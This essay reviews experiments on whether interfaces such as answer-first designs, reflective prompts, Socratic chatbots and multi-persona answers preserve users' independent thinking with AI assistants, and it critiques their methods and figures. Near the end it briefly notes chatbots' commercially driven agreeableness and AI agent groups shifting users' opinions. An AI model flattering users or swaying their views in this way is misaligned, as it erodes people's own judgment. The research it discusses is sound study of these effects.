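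Students who had both the training and ChatGPT got about the same marks as other ChatGPT users, and their ideas were about as varied as those of other trained students. Asirvatham and colleagues suggest that trained students kept using the skill instead of leaving the task to ChatGPT. But a trained student could have asked ChatGPT to add causes and possible failures, and the finished text would look much the same. The researchers also told trained students to apply what they had just learned, so the gains may partly reflect students following that instruction for the rest of the class.

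The researchers randomly assigned whole classes, not individual students, and the trial's public registration lists only 13 classes (Asirvatham, 2025, *Causal Reasoning and AI-Assisted Decision Making*). Students in the same class share teachers and friends, so their answers tend to be alike. If differences between classes accounted for just 2% of the variation in marks, 1,053 students in classes of about 81 would provide as much information as about 405 students assigned individually (1,053 ÷ (1 + 80 × 0.02)). The gain from ChatGPT is probably too large to be due to chance, but the smaller effects of combining it with training are less certain.

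Bocconi University describes the study as a collaboration with OpenAI, and the registration lists four investigators from the company. OpenAI's own account, *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026), says that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT" because they had to evaluate its responses. The experiment doesn't show this, since a student could have pasted in a response without evaluating it.

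Asirvatham and colleagues didn't test students unaided after they had used ChatGPT, and they acknowledge that they can't say whether the students learned anything that lasted. OpenAI benefits if universities see ChatGPT as a complement to teaching, so it would be useful for researchers without ties to the company to repeat the experiment and add an unaided test.

### Structured prompting

Gerlich's follow-up to his survey, *From Offloading to Engagement* (2025), tested a way of using ChatGPT that leaves the argument to the user. The 150 participants, 50 each from Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, wrote about the advantages and disadvantages of democracy. They did this alone, with ChatGPT used however they liked, and with ChatGPT used in five steps:

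1. Think about the question without AI and sketch an argument.
2. Ask ChatGPT only for facts and background.
3. Revise the argument without copying ChatGPT's text.
4. Ask ChatGPT for counterarguments and anything missing.
5. Make the final revisions.

Experts scored each answer out of 30 without knowing how it had been written. The average was 18.35 for people working alone, about 20.9 for those using ChatGPT without guidance and 26.15 for those using the five steps.

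It's hard to tell how much of that gain came from the steps. The paper says that participants did the tasks in varying orders, but also that everybody worked alone first, then with unguided ChatGPT, then with the steps. If the second account is right, people wrote their best answer on their third attempt at the same question, after ChatGPT had helped them once. Facilitators also watched participants' screens during the guided task and corrected anyone who broke the rules, which wouldn't happen to someone using the steps at home.

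The scoring also rewarded counterarguments, and the fourth step is to ask ChatGPT for them. A higher score might therefore reflect ChatGPT's output as much as the user's own thinking.

Participants filled in the questionnaire on cognitive offloading only once, after all three tasks, so their answers can't show that they offloaded less during one task than another. The paper nevertheless concludes that the steps reduced offloading. Unguided ChatGPT raised scores by 2.56 points, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance, but the abstract states that it did not improve reasoning. Participants did not write about a new question without AI afterwards, so the trial didn't test whether they had learned to argue better.

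### Answering before the AI does

Designers can also make people think before they accept an answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, call such designs "cognitive forcing functions", a term from medicine. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was right about the highest-carbohydrate ingredient 75% of the time.

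Some people saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it or click a button to get it. Each participant tried two designs. The table shows how often people found the right ingredient to remove.

| Condition | All questions | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% |
| Answer first, wait or click | 57% | 27% |

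The three forcing designs reduced the share of people who followed wrong advice from 64% to 48%. But when the AI was wrong, people using these designs still did much worse than people without AI. Results did not clearly differ between the three designs, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to simply waiting.

The designs barely changed overall accuracy, so they must have made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. We can estimate by how much, because three-quarters of the advice was correct. People who saw it immediately must have found the right ingredient on about 72% of those questions, since 0.75 × 72 + 0.25 × 8 = 56. The same calculation gives about 67% for the forcing designs. They therefore gained 19 points when the AI was wrong and lost 5 when it was right. If p is the share of correct advice, the gain and the loss cancel out when

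19(1 − p) = 5p

This gives p = 19/24, or about 79%. If the AI is more accurate than that, forcing people to think would reduce their average accuracy. The five-point loss could easily be due to chance, so the true break-even point may be much higher, but forcing clearly helps less as the AI makes fewer errors.

Other experiments suggest that answering first offers limited protection. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, all participants answered the questions before discussing them with an AI, yet many still abandoned correct answers. In Vicente and Matute's tissue experiment, classifying a whole set of images alone didn't stop people from adopting the AI's mistake afterwards.

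Newer work extends cognitive forcing to open-ended tasks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) applies it to AI-assisted writing and warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and worsen performance. Ghosh and colleagues describe a system in which users must commit to a position before the AI shows them counterarguments. This might suit a question such as whether universities should require admission tests, but people who have just committed to a view may defend it more stubbornly.

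### Prompts to reflect during a search

In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Generative AI Search with Metacognitive Prompts*, Singh, Guan and Rieh (2025) asked 40 students at the University of Texas at Austin to research AI's effects on education with the AI search tool Perplexity. While they searched, half received prompts such as "What perspectives might you be missing from your current understanding?" The students thought software was sending these, but a researcher watching over Zoom chose when to send each one.

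Students who received prompts covered 4.9 topics on average, compared with 2.6 for the others. Of those with prompts, 80% followed up an idea with further questions, compared with 50% of those without. Six of the 20 students without prompts stopped within ten minutes, compared with one of the 20 who received them. The prompts did not clearly lead students to open more sources or add their own ideas to their notes more often.

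The prompts also helped at least one student realise that their notes covered only the benefits of AI because Perplexity had mentioned only benefits. The student then asked about the drawbacks. Another student, when prompted to summarise what they had learned, asked Perplexity for a summary. Some students found the prompts disruptive because they arrived in the middle of a thought.

Singh, Taneja and colleagues (2026) automated the prompts in *MetaCues*, because a researcher can't watch every search. They tested them with 146 people, using GPT-4o for the search. The prompts led people to ask a wider range of questions when researching whether students should be allowed to listen to music in exams (d = 0.40). The difference was smaller for a social media ban for under-16s (d = 0.16) and could easily be due to chance. People knew more about social media beforehand and may have had firmer opinions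 about it. If so, the prompts could be least useful on the political questions where slant matters most.

People who received the automated prompts were also more confident in their final opinions. This greater confidence is an improvement only if those opinions were better supported. The researchers tested what people had learned but have not yet reported the results.

### Chatbots that ask questions

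A Socratic chatbot asks users to explain and defend their ideas instead of giving them an answer. If a user asks about admission tests, it might reply, "Why do you think a test would be fairer than an interview?"

In *Enhancing Critical Thinking in Education by means of a Socratic Chatbot*, Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2024) built a Socratic chatbot from Llama 2, a small model that can run on a laptop. They found that it supported critical thinking better than standard chatbots did, but language models played the student and judged the results. In one conversation, the chatbot told the simulated student that it was assuming a lot, and the student replied, "You're right, I'm making assumptions." A real student with a deadline might leave and ask ChatGPT instead. Simulation is an inexpensive way to find faults in a chatbot, but it can't show whether people learn from using it.

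Ghosh and colleagues report that Xi and colleagues tested a Socratic chatbot with 94 university students. The students who used it got higher marks on their research projects and higher scores for reflective thinking, and some said it made them less dependent on AI. A test with real students is much better evidence than a simulation, but marks for a project done with a chatbot's help can't show how well the students would reason without it.

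Questions may work better when they come with some information. Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) compared four kinds of assistant in a laboratory study with 80 people. The assistant that combined reflective questions with expert advice guided people's decisions better than those that gave only questions, only advice or neither. This makes sense, because someone who knows nothing about admission tests, for example, can't work out by reflection whether the tests predict grades.

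Bastani and colleagues' experiment in Turkey comes closest to testing how this approach affects unaided performance. Pupils who had practised with a chatbot that gave hints did no better in the exam than those who had used textbooks.

### Uncertainty, sources and several voices

Showing uncertainty requires less of the user than answering questions does. One of Buçinca and colleagues' designs displayed the AI's confidence whenever it was low, but this worked no better than showing the explanation alone. By contrast, Steyvers and colleagues found that people trusted an answer less if its explanation began with "I am not sure". People may notice doubt more in the answer itself than in a percentage beside it.

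Sources only help people who open them. In the *MetaCues* study, people searching without prompts opened just over a fifth of the sources on average, even though the researchers had encouraged them to explore the links. Ordinary users in a hurry probably open fewer. People can see labels on the sources without clicking, but those who saw partisan labels in He and colleagues' fact-checking experiment still tended to accept the chatbot's verdicts.

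Warning users about the AI itself has worked little better. Warnings failed to reduce the influence of a biased writing assistant, and a warning that a chatbot had a partisan bias made people resist it even when it was right.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a bigger change, a "multi-persona" interface that replaces the single answer with several. In their mock-up, a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher each give a different view of the same question. The researchers argue that users would then have to compare the answers, that visible disagreement would show that a question is contested, and that the interface could include views that a single summary leaves out.

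This is a proposal based on a review of other research, and nobody has tested the interface on users. All the voices would typically come from the same model, so if that model tends to leave out the fact that wealthy applicants can pay for help with their personal essays, four personas might all leave it out too. The user could then feel surer of having heard every side. Users might also read only the persona they agree with, just as most people in He and colleagues' experiment chose a chatbot they agreed with when they had a choice.

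Using several AI agents can also put pressure on the user. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) investigated whether a group of AI agents sways people, as a group of people often does. Ghosh and colleagues, who cite the study, report that a group shifted opinions on topics such as self-driving cars and violent video games more than a single agent did, especially among younger and less educated people. They use this result both to support showing people several perspectives and to warn about groups that all agree. It supports the warning better, because a larger shift in opinion doesn't mean that people considered more views.

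To test the proposal, researchers could randomly assign people to receive one answer, four answers that agree or four that disagree, keeping the facts and total length the same. They could then ask everyone to make the best case for each side of a new question without AI.

### What the trials compared

| Remedy | Compared with | Main result | Unaided test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-reasoning training (Asirvatham and colleagues) | A game without lessons, with and without ChatGPT | More varied ideas, no gain in marks | No |
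| Structured prompting (*From Offloading to Engagement*) | Unguided ChatGPT and no AI | Higher scores, but possibly from practice | No |
| Answer first, wait or click (Buçinca and colleagues) | Immediate advice and no AI | Fewer copied errors | No |
| Prompts from a researcher (Singh and colleagues) | The same search without prompts | More topics covered | No |
| Automated prompts (Singh and colleagues) | The same search without prompts | Wider questions on one of two topics | Learning test, results not yet reported |
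| Hints instead of solutions (Bastani and colleagues) | Plain chatbot and textbooks | Much better practice grades | Yes, about the same as textbooks |

Most of these remedies changed what people did while the researchers were helping them. That may be enough for a doctor or loan officer who will always have the same system at work, but schools also need to know what pupils can do once the prompts stop.

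### Who pays for the friction

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that people liked the most effective designs least. The average ratings are weak evidence for this. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, but the lower ratings for trust (3.72 compared with 3.91 out of 5) and for wanting to use them (3.62 compared with 3.78) could be due to chance. The stronger evidence is that people who trusted or liked a design more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong.

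Friction also takes time. Someone who asks a chatbot ten questions a day and waits 30 seconds for each answer spends about 30 hours a year waiting. Suppose 5% of the answers are wrong, or about 180 a year, and that waiting reduces the share of these errors the user copies by 16 percentage points, as the forcing designs did on average. The user then avoids about 29 errors a year and waits roughly an hour for each one avoided. That is worthwhile if the error concerns a pension, but not if it concerns a film's release date. Adding friction only to important decisions would make more sense, though the chatbot would need some way to recognise them.

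The forcing designs helped people notice the AI's errors whether or not they enjoyed thinking, but the benefit in correcting those errors may go mainly to people who do. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of people who chose the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among those with a high need for cognition (a tendency to enjoy thinking) and from 9% to 26% among those with a low need. The share who also chose the best replacement rose from 2% to 11% in the first group but only from 3% to 6% in the second, an increase that could be due to chance.

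With structured prompting, participants aged 14 to 18 gained 6.9 points, less than the overall average gain of 7.8, so they ended up further behind the average. *From Offloading to Engagement* nevertheless reports that structured prompting narrows gaps between groups, partly on the grounds that these teenagers improved by 51%, compared with 43% for everyone. Their percentage is higher only because they started from a lower score.

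Developers have commercial reasons not to make users wait or answer questions, since users can switch to a rival that replies at once. Ghosh and colleagues attribute chatbots' agreeableness partly to companies' efforts to keep users engaged, and acknowledge that the single-answer format succeeds partly because it takes users so little effort. Developers could make a questioning mode optional, but the people who turn it on may be those who need it least. Schools and employers are better placed to require it, because pupils and staff can't switch chatbots as easily, at least during an exam or a supervised task.
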